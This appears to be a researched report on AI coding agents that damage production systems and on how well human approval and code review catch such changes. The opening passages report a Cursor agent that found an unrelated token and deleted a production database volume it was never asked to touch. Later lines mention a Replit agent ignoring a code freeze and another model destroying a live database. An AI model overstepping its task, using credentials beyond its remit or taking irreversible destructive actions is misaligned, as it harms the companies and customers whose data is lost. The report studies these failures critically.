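The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some login details didn't match. To fix this, it set out to delete a volume, the disk space that holds a database's files. It searched for a token, a long password that programs use to identify themselves, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single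 request:

```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

Railway carried out the request without asking anyone to confirm. Crane doesn't say in the post whether Cursor's own approval prompts were on. If an engineer had seen the request, the word "delete" should have been enough reason to reject it, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. But the identifier doesn't show that the volume held production data, so an engineer who thought it belonged to staging might have let the request through.

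The agent had apparently made the same mistake, since it wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Ji and colleagues treat PocketOS as an example of an instruction with a missing boundary, and a stricter instruction might have helped. But the deletion was not part of the agent's task, and describing the task more precisely doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from adding steps. Crane's project had written safety rules, but the one quoted in the post bans destructive commands in Git, the program that tracks versions of code, and doesn't cover Railway.

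Crane argues that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. They disagree partly about what "narrower" means. A token limited to the production environment might still have allowed the deletion of a production volume. PocketOS needed a token limited to one kind of operation, which is what Crane asks for.

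They agree that deletions through Railway's programming interface had no undo. A customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to reverse it, but the same deletion through the interface took effect at once. The safeguard therefore covered only the website, which agents don't usually use. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume, and a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a 2026 support thread, that the interface bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. The thread doesn't establish whether an agent was involved.

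Crane also found that Railway stored a volume's backups with the volume, so they appeared to have been deleted with it. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. That Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours.

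During those first days, nobody at PocketOS knew whether the data still existed. Railway then recovered it, apparently all of it, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported after Crane announced the recovery on April 27. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and to the backups themselves.

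### The television series that an agent didn't delete

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series. Its unnamed sources blamed the production company, Mastiff, for giving an agent access to the server. Reports such as *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) spread the story worldwide within a day or two.

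On the first day, Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, noted that the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical breakdown and didn't know of any involvement by AI. TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the edit by mistake and that a backup had failed. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, and Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reported the correction. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again, but the premiere moved from November to 2027.

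After an investigation, a named TV4 executive blamed a person and a broken backup. TV4 and Mastiff have reputations to protect, which is a reason to doubt this account, but it isn't flattering to them either. Unless better evidence for the original story appears, the deletion is best classed as an accident caused by a person.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, describes another case from the summer, in which a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. The evidence is thin because it comes from one news report, without the detail that Crane and Railway supplied about PocketOS. But the mistake resembles those at Replit and PocketOS, where live data also looked like test data.

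### Missing approval and failed approval

In most of these cases, no one seems to have approved the action. Replit's agent ignored a freeze that no setting enforced, and Railway deleted the PocketOS volume as soon as it received the request. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only after the Cost Explorer outage. The March outage is the exception, because an engineer considered the agent's advice and misjudged it.

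An approver at Replit or PocketOS might well have shared the agent's false belief about which data was live, so these incidents don't show that approval usually works or that companies just need more of it. The approval prompt would have needed to show what the target was, for example by adding "production, in use by 40 rental firms" to the volume's identifier. An agent that has misidentified the target will also describe it wrongly, so the label has to come from the cloud provider or another source that the agent can't alter.

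Failed approvals are also harder to find in the record. If an agent deletes a database unprompted, the incident is reported as the agent's failure, but if an engineer approved the deletion, the company may well classify it as human error, and reporters may never hear of it. The record will therefore overstate how often approval was missing relative to how often a person approved a bad change.

None of this shows how often agents do damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by a company that sells security software, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. If agents had made a million changes in that time, the rate would be about one in 5,300, which would worry anyone who runs a large service. If they had made a billion, it would be about one in 5.3 million, which is better than most engineers could hope for.

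The number of cases is also uncertain. Companies have little reason to publicise a mistake they repaired in an hour, while a founder with a large following may well post about one that took a weekend to fix. Some reported cases did not involve an agent, as TV4 found. To calculate a fault rate, a company would have to log every change its agents make and record which ones caused a fault.

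## How often changes made by people fail

An agent that breaks something in one change out of 50 would be a liability at a company where engineers do so in one out of 1,000, but an improvement where they do so in one out of ten.

The baseline for judging an agent is the share of people's changes that cause an outage. Engineers often quote a different figure, the share of outages that changes cause. That figure can be well over half even when only a very small share of changes cause an outage.

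### Most outages can come from changes when few changes fail

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes in a year and has 100 outages. Changes cause 70 of the outages, and other problems, such as failed disks and traffic surges, cause the remaining 30. Changes therefore cause 70% of the outages, but only 0.7% of changes cause one. The table shows how these two percentages change under different assumptions about the company.

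| | Changes | Outages from changes | Other outages | Share of outages that changes cause | Share of changes that cause an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original year | 10,000 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0.7% |
| Twice as many changes | 20,000 | 140 | 30 | 82% | 0.7% |
| More reliable hardware | 10,000 | 70 | 10 | 88% | 0.7% |
| Few changes, each very risky | 200 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 35% |

If a company makes *C* changes, a share *f* of them each cause one outage, and *O* outages have other causes, the share of outages that changes cause is

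*C* × *f* / (*C* × *f* + *O*).

Nobody can work back from that share to *f* without also knowing how many changes and how many outages there were.

Some companies now match the second row of the table. Spotify reports that AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes it merges each month (InfoQ, *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*, 2026). If the same share of changes fails as before, the number of failures will also more than double.

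### How many outages start with a change

The best-known figure comes from Google's *Introduction*, the first chapter of a book on site reliability engineering, which states that roughly 70% of outages are due to changes in a live system. The chapter doesn't explain how Google counted them. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* has more detail. It covers thousands of post-mortems, the reports that engineers write after serious incidents, from 2010 to 2017, and lists the eight most common triggers:

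| Trigger | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| New version of a program | 37% |
| New configuration | 31% |
| Change in users' behaviour | 9% |
| Processing pipeline | 6% |
| Change by a service provider | 5% |
| Performance decay | 5% |
| Capacity management | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

New programs and new configurations together triggered 68% of the outages, which fits the 70% claim. The total rises to 82% if changes in users' behaviour and changes by service providers also count, and Google's chapter does at one point count a new type of user traffic as a change. For infrastructure agents, the notable figure is the 31% of outages triggered by new configurations, nearly as many as new programs triggered.

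The event that triggers an outage may not be its underlying cause. For example, a new setting may trigger an outage by exposing a bug that has been in a program for a year, in which case the bug is the cause. Google also classified outages by cause, and the most common were faulty software (41%) and failures in the development process (20%).

Other companies' figures are lower, partly because they measure something different. Ghosh and colleagues (2022) studied severe incidents at a large cloud service, and Tian and colleagues used their breakdown to set how often each kind of fault appears in SRE-Marathon. Code bugs caused 27.0% of the incidents and configuration bugs 12.5%, for a total of 39.5%. Deployment problems caused another 13.2%. These categories describe causes, so they don't show how many incidents began with a recent change. A bug in old code may have no effect until traffic rises,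 and some incidents attributed to infrastructure or to a dependency on another service may have started with somebody else's change.

In *Incidents*, Subbu ranked triggers by their effect on customers instead of counting incidents. Changes were still the most common trigger, but they accounted for only about a third of the harm. Both results could be true of the same company. For example, if seven bad changes each cause ten minutes of downtime and three power failures each cause two hours, changes cause 70% of the outages but 16% of the downtime. Engineers can usually reverse a bad change faster than they can repair a power supply.

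### What engineers report about their own changes

The most widely used source for the share of changes that fail is DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that began as DevOps Research and Assessment. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). One question asked roughly what percentage of their changes to production or releases to users degraded the service and then needed a repair, such as a rollback or a patch.

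| Share of changes that failed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 0–2% | 8.5% |
| 2–4% | 8.1% |
| 4–8% | 19.6% |
| 8–16% | 26.0% |
| 16–32% | 19.5% |
| 32–64% | 12.5% |
| More than 64% | 5.9% |

The median answer falls between 8% and 16%, and more than a third of respondents put their rate above 16%. These rates are much higher than the invented company's above, but DORA's question covers any degraded service that needs fixing, while Google's post-mortems cover serious incidents. Many of the failures DORA counts are short. About a fifth of respondents said they generally restore service within an hour of a bad change, and 57% said within a day.

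The survey counts each respondent once, however many changes their team makes, so it doesn't show that 8% to 16% of all changes fail. Nearly a quarter of respondents deploy less than once a month, while 16% deploy several times a day. Suppose one team makes 1,000 changes a month and 2% fail, and another makes ten and 30% fail. The average of the two rates is 16%, but only 23 of the 1,010 changes fail, or 2.3%. If teams that deploy often also have lower failure rates, as DORA's most successful groups of teams do, the failure rate across all changes is lower than the typical respondent's rate.

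The answers are also estimates, which respondents need not have checked against any records. The respondents are not a random sample of software teams, because DORA recruited them through blog posts, emails and social media, and paid for a panel to reach groups and industries that would otherwise be missing. The question covers both infrastructure changes and ordinary software releases, so it gives no separate failure rate for infrastructure changes.

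DORA advises teams to compare a service with its own past, and RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025) calls it a mistake to use DORA's results as benchmarks. RedMonk, an analyst firm that counts Google among its clients, explains that DORA used to sort teams into low, medium, high and elite groups by patterns in each year's survey answers, so the standard for "elite" changed from year to year. DORA dropped those groups in 2025.

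*State of AI Impact in Engineering*, a report by DX, which sells tools for measuring software teams, uses a much lower industry benchmark of 4% for change failure rate. It reports that many organisations now swing about three percentage points above or below that benchmark. DX's customers may be better than average, or may count fewer things as failures. Any baseline between about 4% and 16% is defensible, so whether an agent that failed in 8% of its changes looks good or bad depends on the baseline chosen.

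Different rules for counting failures can alone produce a gap this large. Stripe deployed its payment systems 5,978 times in one year, and automatic checks rolled back 1,100 of those deployments (paddo, 2026, *The Rollback Is the Product*). The systems were still available more than 99.999% of the time, so most of the rolled-back deployments could not have done users much harm. Stripe's failure rate is 18% if every rollback counts as a failure, but presumably far lower if only degraded service counts. Stripe hasn't said how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

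DORA's rates mostly describe people working with an AI assistant. By mid-2025, 90% of respondents used AI at work, but 61% had never used it in a mode where an agent makes changes without direct oversight. A baseline for engineers working without AI would have to come from older data.

### AI use and unstable releases

DORA also looked at whether people who use AI more report more failures. It scored each respondent's AI adoption by how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it to solve problems. It scored instability from the change failure rate and the rework rate, which is the share of deployments that a team didn't plan but had to make to fix a bug that users could see. The median rework rate was also between 8% and 16%.

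DORA estimates that, of two people with the same traits, environment and working methods, the one with higher AI adoption will report more instability, but also faster delivery, better code and greater personal effectiveness. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that these effects are in standard deviations, so they can't be read as percentages. They are all small on DORA's chart, about a fifth of a standard deviation or less.

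In 2024, DORA linked a 25% increase in AI adoption to a 7.2% increase in instability and a 1.5% fall in delivery speed. By 2025, AI adoption was linked to faster delivery, but still to more instability. DORA also tested the argument that instability matters less when AI helps teams fix bugs quickly, and found no evidence for it. Unstable releases were linked to burnout and worse products regardless of how much AI people used.

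This correlation comes from a single survey and can't show that AI caused the failures. DORA's researchers draw a diagram of what they think influences what, then adjust for the common causes in it, such as experience and stable priorities. The adjustment only works for causes they thought of and measured. For example, a team with an impossible deadline might use AI more and also skip its tests. The instability might also have come first, if teams with constant outages turned to AI for help with them. The result is still evidence against the idea that wider use of AI had already made releases safer by 2025. It provides much less evidence about agents that change infrastructure, which most respondents had never used.

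Later figures disagree widely. 7ynk3r (2026), in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, reports that the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after AI adoption in the financial model from DORA's 2026 analysis of the return on AI investment. That rise was not measured. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, reports measured data from 22,000 developers over two years, in which production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, to about 3.4 times their earlier level.

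The two figures differ so much partly because incidents per pull request is not a failure rate. An incident may have nothing to do with a recent change, and a company that improves its monitoring will record more incidents without having more faults. Still, better monitoring alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 3.4. If even a modest part of it reflects bad changes, the 2025 survey already describes software teams' performance with AI too favourably.

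### Bad changes that passed the checks

Large outages at well-run companies show how a fault gets past review and testing. Paddo's article summarises the post-mortems for several of them and attributes none of these outages to a language model agent.

On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had what its chief executive called its worst outage since 2019. It began when a change to database permissions made a routine query return duplicate rows. Cloudflare's software used the query's results to build a file for detecting bots, and the duplicates made the file too big for the program that read it. The program crashed instead of handling the error, and the disruption lasted nearly six hours.

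A reviewer could have read the permissions change closely and found nothing wrong. To see the danger, they would have had to know about the query, the file built from it, and the limit in a program that used the file. The file didn't go through the review and testing that Cloudflare applies to code, because no person had written it. Cloudflare has since promised to treat such files as cautiously as files from its users.

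Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which delivers websites and applications to users, failed for eight and a half hours on October 29, 2025. The trigger was a customer's configuration, which Microsoft describes as "valid and non-malicious". Two versions of Azure's control system processed it, and together they produced settings that set off a dormant bug. Azure had a staged rollout and a saved copy of the last good configuration, but no test that covered both versions at once. Testing each version separately would have given engineers no reason to suspect a problem.

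AWS's outage of October 19, 2025 came from a timing flaw in existing software, not from a new change that anyone could have reviewed. Two copies of the same program were updating DNS records. One copy stalled, and the other applied a newer set of records. The stalled copy then resumed and replaced the newer set with its older one. The other copy, which was deleting outdated records, deleted that older set even though it was now live. AWS's database service DynamoDB was down for nearly three hours, and other services were affected for about 14 hours. Because the flaw appeared only with unlucky timing, the program could pass its tests and run correctly for a long time without revealing it.

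These cases also show that the number of outages attributed to changes depends on what counts as a change. Changes caused all three outages if every altered setting or record counts, but only one if the definition is limited to changes made by the company's own engineers.

The Cloudflare and Azure outages came from actions that were reasonable in themselves but had a bad effect somewhere else, whereas the agents at Replit and PocketOS took plainly destructive actions against the wrong data. An agent could also make the first kind of mistake, but there is no evidence on whether it would do so more or less often than a person would. Famous outages are a poor sample, because companies seldom publish a detailed post-mortem of a mistyped command that took down one internal tool. GitHub's incidents in February 2026 were closer to everyday failures. According to paddo, nearly all of them came from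 configuration, including a cache setting, a permissions change and a faulty network configuration.

A series of outages in November 2026 may have happened because companies are fixing security flaws on a much larger scale than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). Microsoft's Exchange Online email service went down for nearly a day, a router fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights, and United Airlines and the National Security Agency had shorter or less well-explained failures. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and said the authorities believe the increase in security fixes caused the disruptions. AI models have found thousands of security flaws in recent months, and each one needs a patch.

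If Clayton is right, more changes are leading to more outages on a national scale, the same pattern as in the second row of the first table. Rushed patches may also fail more often than ordinary ones. But the details published so far only loosely support this explanation. Microsoft blamed two bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months, and nobody has said publicly that a patch caused the router fault.

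### Putting agents and people on the same scale

DORA's change failure rate and an agent's benchmark score count different kinds of failure. A change counts towards DORA's rate only if it makes a service worse, so an engineer who spends an hour on an outage without fixing it adds nothing to the rate. An agent can fail a benchmark repair by leaving a broken service as it was. Even the best agents failed about four in ten of the repairs in Incident-Arena, but comparing that figure with DORA's median does not show that agents are several times worse than people.

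The work also differs, because most changes at a company are routine, whereas researchers choose benchmark faults for their difficulty. In SRE-Marathon, every fault that arrives as a code change has already passed the affected service's unit tests, and faults arrive four times as fast at the end of a run as at the start. Tian and colleagues say they designed this schedule to stress agents, not to match a typical hour in production. The agents' changes in these tests are also not reviewed, while most of the changes counted in people's failure rates were.

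The workplace data doesn't yet link reviewed changes to their later failures, as paddo points out about both Faros's data and a June 2026 survey by the monitoring company New Relic. In the survey, as cited by paddo, 94% of 200 engineering leaders rated AI-generated code as better than human code at the moment of review, and 78% reported more incidents that they traced to AI-generated code. Both could be true if AI's mistakes are harder to see, or if there is more AI-written code.

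To make the comparison, a company's log of changes and faults must also show who or what wrote each change, what kind of change it was, and which reviews and checks it passed. The kind of change matters because managers tend to give agents the easier work. In this invented example, an agent and a group of engineers each make 1,000 changes:

| | Agent | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine changes that failed | 18 of 900 (2%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
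| Network changes that failed | 10 of 100 (10%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| All changes that failed | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) |

The agent fails more often than the engineers at both kinds of work, but its overall failure rate is less than half theirs because it handled most of the routine changes. Comparing failure rates within each kind of work would reveal this. Randomly assigning similar tasks to agents and engineers would be better, because it would also balance differences that nobody recorded, such as which services are fragile.

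Such a trial would need about 2,300 changes from the agent and as many from the company's engineers to have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 2% at the usual 5% significance level. A big company could collect that many routine changes fairly quickly, but it would struggle to collect enough database deletions or changes to its core network, which are rarer and do the most damage when they go wrong.

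## How many wrong changes reviewers catch

No published study appears to have measured how often operators stop a wrong infrastructure change proposed by an agent. In *ARGUS* (2026), the study with the closest setting, six engineers from one on-call team assessed an agent that diagnoses Kubernetes incidents. The paper notes that they verify each command before running it, but this doesn't show how many wrong commands they would stop.

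Detection rates are available only from other kinds of work. In some experiments, people decided whether to approve an agent's requests in office or household tasks. In others, programmers looked for defects that researchers had planted in code. Reviewers typically caught between 40% and 75% of the errors, but none of them was responsible for a live system.

### Approving an agent's requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful experiment on approval prompts. Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent (960 decisions in total). Half of the requests were harmful, meaning they broke a restriction the user had set. The tasks involved email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing.

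In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file that contains the raw invoice rows. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a person can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file. Two-thirds of the harmful requests likewise looked acceptable when viewed without the earlier steps.

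Each participant used one of four interfaces. Participants approved 55.0% of the harmful requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% with a full log of the agent's actions, and 24.2% when the interface also summarised the consequences. The table shows these results as detection rates, along with their drawbacks.

| What the participant saw | Harmful requests stopped | Sound requests refused | Median time per decision |
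|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving participants more information, and the further gain from the summary may be due to chance. After adjustment, participants with the summary approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than those with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either interface.

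With the summary, reviewers also refused more sound changes and took longer to decide. If the invented agent from earlier made 1,000 changes, 40 of them wrong, then at the rates in the table 22 wrong changes would get past reviewers who saw the short description and about 10 would get past those who saw the summary. Reviewers with the summary would also refuse 136 sound changes instead of 80, and would spend nearly five more hours on the decisions if each took the median time. Stopping 12 more wrong changes would be worth the extra refusals and time if one of them would have deleted a database, but probably not if they all affected test servers.

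The four interfaces have rough equivalents in infrastructure work. A prompt that contains only `terraform apply` is like the short description, and the volume identifier in the PocketOS request is like the exact details. A summary would have to be something like "this deletes the database that holds customers' bookings".

The percentages apply less well to engineers at work. Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media, and only 20 people used each interface. Engineers who know their own systems might catch more. But harmful requests would be much rarer than the study's one in two, and people tend to look less carefully for things they rarely find.

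Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a milder error, in which an agent does more than the user asked. Participants with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action stopped 59.7% of the excess ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

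Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent telephone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, participants approved 32% of the excess actions instead of 40%. Even so, 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. An on-call engineer faces a similar choice when an agent asked to restart one service also proposes to restart a neighbouring one.

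Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, telling the agent in each category to go ahead, ask first or never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of the rules still depended on their judgement when the agent asked. They approved 66.8% of the excess actions they were asked about. The comparison with the first group isn't exact, because participants who had chosen "never" didn't get a prompt.

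Reading an agent's record of its work can also mislead people. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. Across three set tasks, 16 of 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two. The researchers later built a new interface, which helped another 12 people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. It also made them more confident when they missed an error.

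### Finding planted defects in code

Code review experiments test a different skill, because the reviewer has to find a fault in the code and not just decide whether to allow an action. Their advantage is that researchers know exactly where the fault is.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people, most of them software developers, a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing employees' holidays. The change contained one of two security flaws. Either an attacker could slip database commands into an employee number, or the program accepted a negative amount where only a positive one made sense. After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the change contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Sixty people (41%) still didn't find it, so the detection rate was at most 59%, including people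 who needed the warning. More participants found the database flaw, a textbook example, than the negative amount.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with 150 participants, found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist brought no significant further gain, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the change. An infrastructure team could similarly ask reviewers whether a change destroys anything that holds data, but nobody seems to have tested how much that would help.

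People also miss defects in code written by AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes returned code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

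In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but much of it couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's bill ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would give the right answer, but testing a charge together with a refund of the same size would have revealed the error, because the total should have been zero. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, they produced the evidence they needed but didn't recognise what it meant.

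Participants fixed 39% of the defects on average, but the rate ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest. Their overall rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions did. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. An experienced engineer looking for a familiar mistake may therefore do much better than 39%.

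Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, got a similar result with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true when a program reaches that point. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, and were about equally confident in both cases. That is a detection rate of 49% and a false rejection rate of 26%. Explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit, which is discouraging for approval prompts that rely on the agent to explain its own change.

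Reviewers don't seem to read code more thoroughly when told that AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners and found no increase in thoroughness, although they looked at complex code for up to 60% longer when it had an AI label. The researchers planted faults in the code to make the reviews realistic, but chose not to count how many of them the participants found.

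In Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues' *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code, three of which had planted bugs. An AI label made no detectable difference to their ratings, but they rated the same code as better and more secure when its author was a senior engineer. An agent's change might therefore get an easier review if a senior engineer submits it. Some participants left no comments on code with bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one. The paper doesn't give the share of bugs that reviewers caught.

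In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid experienced programmers to review model-written code containing planted bugs. The programmers took about 50 minutes per item and could run the code, but they caught substantially fewer of the bugs than AI reviewers did. The researchers blamed short reviews, unfamiliar programming libraries and bugs that were hard to find.

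Reviewers who start from an AI review may look at less of the code themselves. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, compared reviews by 29 developers with and without an AI review to start from. Those who had one mostly focused on the code it flagged. They found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

### What an edited file leaves out

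The participants in these experiments could, in principle, find every defect. Braz and colleagues designed their change so that reviewers could detect either flaw, and see how to exploit it, from the visible code alone. Infrastructure files often don't contain enough information for reviewers to do the same.

For example, an agent that has been told to cut costs might reduce how long AWS keeps a database's automated backups. Terraform would print something like this:

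```
~ backup_retention_period = 30 -> 7

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

This edit is easy to read and would be fine for most databases. But if a bug began corrupting the shop's orders 12 days ago, the only good automated backups are more than seven days old, and AWS will delete them once the change takes effect. The plan correctly shows that Terraform will destroy no resources. To spot the danger, a reviewer would have to know when the corruption began, and that information might be in a support ticket or might not exist yet.

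Reviewers of infrastructure changes need to know what a resource holds, which programs depend on it and how busy it currently is. The edited file may not include any of this information, and the permissions change that led to Cloudflare's November 2025 outage didn't. Software reviewers can face the same difficulty when code depends on another system, but infrastructure changes nearly always alter something that other systems already use.

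Reviewers of infrastructure changes probably catch a smaller share of faults that depend on live conditions than detection rates from code review suggest. They may catch a larger share of faults that are obvious from the plan, such as a rule that opens a database to the whole internet.

### How often anyone reviews the change

The participants in these experiments had to look at the material, but in practice some changes go through without any human review. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined pull requests that change an application and its infrastructure together. People reviewed 53.1% of such pull requests by agents in one dataset and 36.2% in another, compared with about 73% of those by developers.

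This lowers the overall detection rate. If people review a share *r* of changes and stop a share *d* of the wrong ones they review, they stop

*r* × *d*

of all wrong changes, provided that wrong changes are as likely to get a review as sound ones. A reviewer who catches half of the faults would then stop 27% of agents' wrong changes in the first dataset and 18% in the second. Teams may choose to review the riskier changes, in which case the true figures would be higher.

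Practitioners also differ in how closely they oversee an agent while it works. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed reviewed an agent's changes step by step.

### Merged is not the same as correct

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* is the largest source of evidence on how people treat agents' infrastructure changes, covering 349,156 GitHub pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. The researchers separated "disclosed" agents, which were identified on the pull request itself, from "silent" agents, which left traces only in the individual commits of someone else's pull request. They also separated out automation bots, which mostly update software versions and opened nearly a third of the pull requests.

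| | People | Silent agents | Disclosed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 199,343 | 27,842 | 10,779 |
| Median lines changed | 71 | 302 | 247 |
| Merged | 78.9% | 87.4% | 76.3% |
| Merge rate compared with people's in the same repository | | 4.0 points lower | 10.4 points lower |

Agents' pull requests are about four times as large as people's, so reviewers have more to read. Maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a repository) merged silent agents' pull requests more often than people's overall, but less often within the same repository. This is because developers tend to use silent agents in repositories where maintainers accept most changes anyway. Maintainers merged 86.2% of people's pull requests in those repositories, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

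The 87.4% merge rate doesn't show that agents' work is good, and the gap within repositories doesn't show that reviewers are catching its faults, because merge rates don't measure how many wrong changes reviewers detect. For example, two teams could each receive 100 pull requests from agents, ten of them wrong. Reviewers on the first team spot eight of the ten, and the authors correct those eight before merging. Reviewers on the second team spot none. Each team also closes five sound requests it no longer needs. Both teams merge 95% of their requests, but the detection rate is 80% on the first team and zero on the second.

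The detection rate can't be worked out from the reasons for refusal either. Maintainers explicitly rejected only 2.8% of the silent agents' refused pull requests and 6.4% of the disclosed agents'. Nobody recorded a reason for 54.0% of the silent agents' refused pull requests and 75.4% of the disclosed agents'. Others were duplicates or had been replaced by a newer version. Combined with the merge rates, these shares suggest that maintainers explicitly rejected about 0.4% of all pull requests from silent agents and 1.5% of all those from disclosed agents. Reviewers may well have stopped many more faults by asking for corrections, but this dataset doesn't show how many.

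The researchers also used the merge rates to group kinds of change by how ready they seem for delegation. They labelled a kind of change "delegate" if maintainers merged silent agents' versions about as often as people's and few of the agents' changes carried a visible risk. They moved it to "targeted review" if at least 15% of the agents' changes broadened permissions, at least 15% might destroy or replace something that stores data, or at least 5% introduced a design weakness. They grouped the main kinds as follows, leaving "upgrade" for further evidence because maintainers merged agents' upgrades much less often.

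| Kind of change | Broadens permissions | May destroy stored data | Adds a design weakness | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify settings | 10.4% | 7.5% | 0.9% | Delegate |
| Fix a fault | 11.9% | 4.2% | 0.5% | Delegate |
| Create new infrastructure | 10.5% | 2.5% | 39.4% | Targeted review |
| Extend existing infrastructure | 24.1% | 5.6% | 6.7% | Targeted review |
| Migrate | 12.3% | 25.3% | 12.0% | Targeted review |
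| Restructure files | 2.0% | 15.2% | 14.9% | Targeted review |
| Remove | 1.7% | 27.9% | 3.3% | Targeted review |
| Upgrade versions | 1.1% | 3.4% | 0.0% | Further evidence needed |

The risk columns are more useful than the groups. The renamed database would count as restructuring, and the table suggests that about one in seven of agents' restructuring changes might destroy stored data, which is a good reason to check the plan for every one. But 7.5% of modifications might also destroy stored data, and the researchers put modifications in the group to delegate. A company with irreplaceable data may not want to delegate them.

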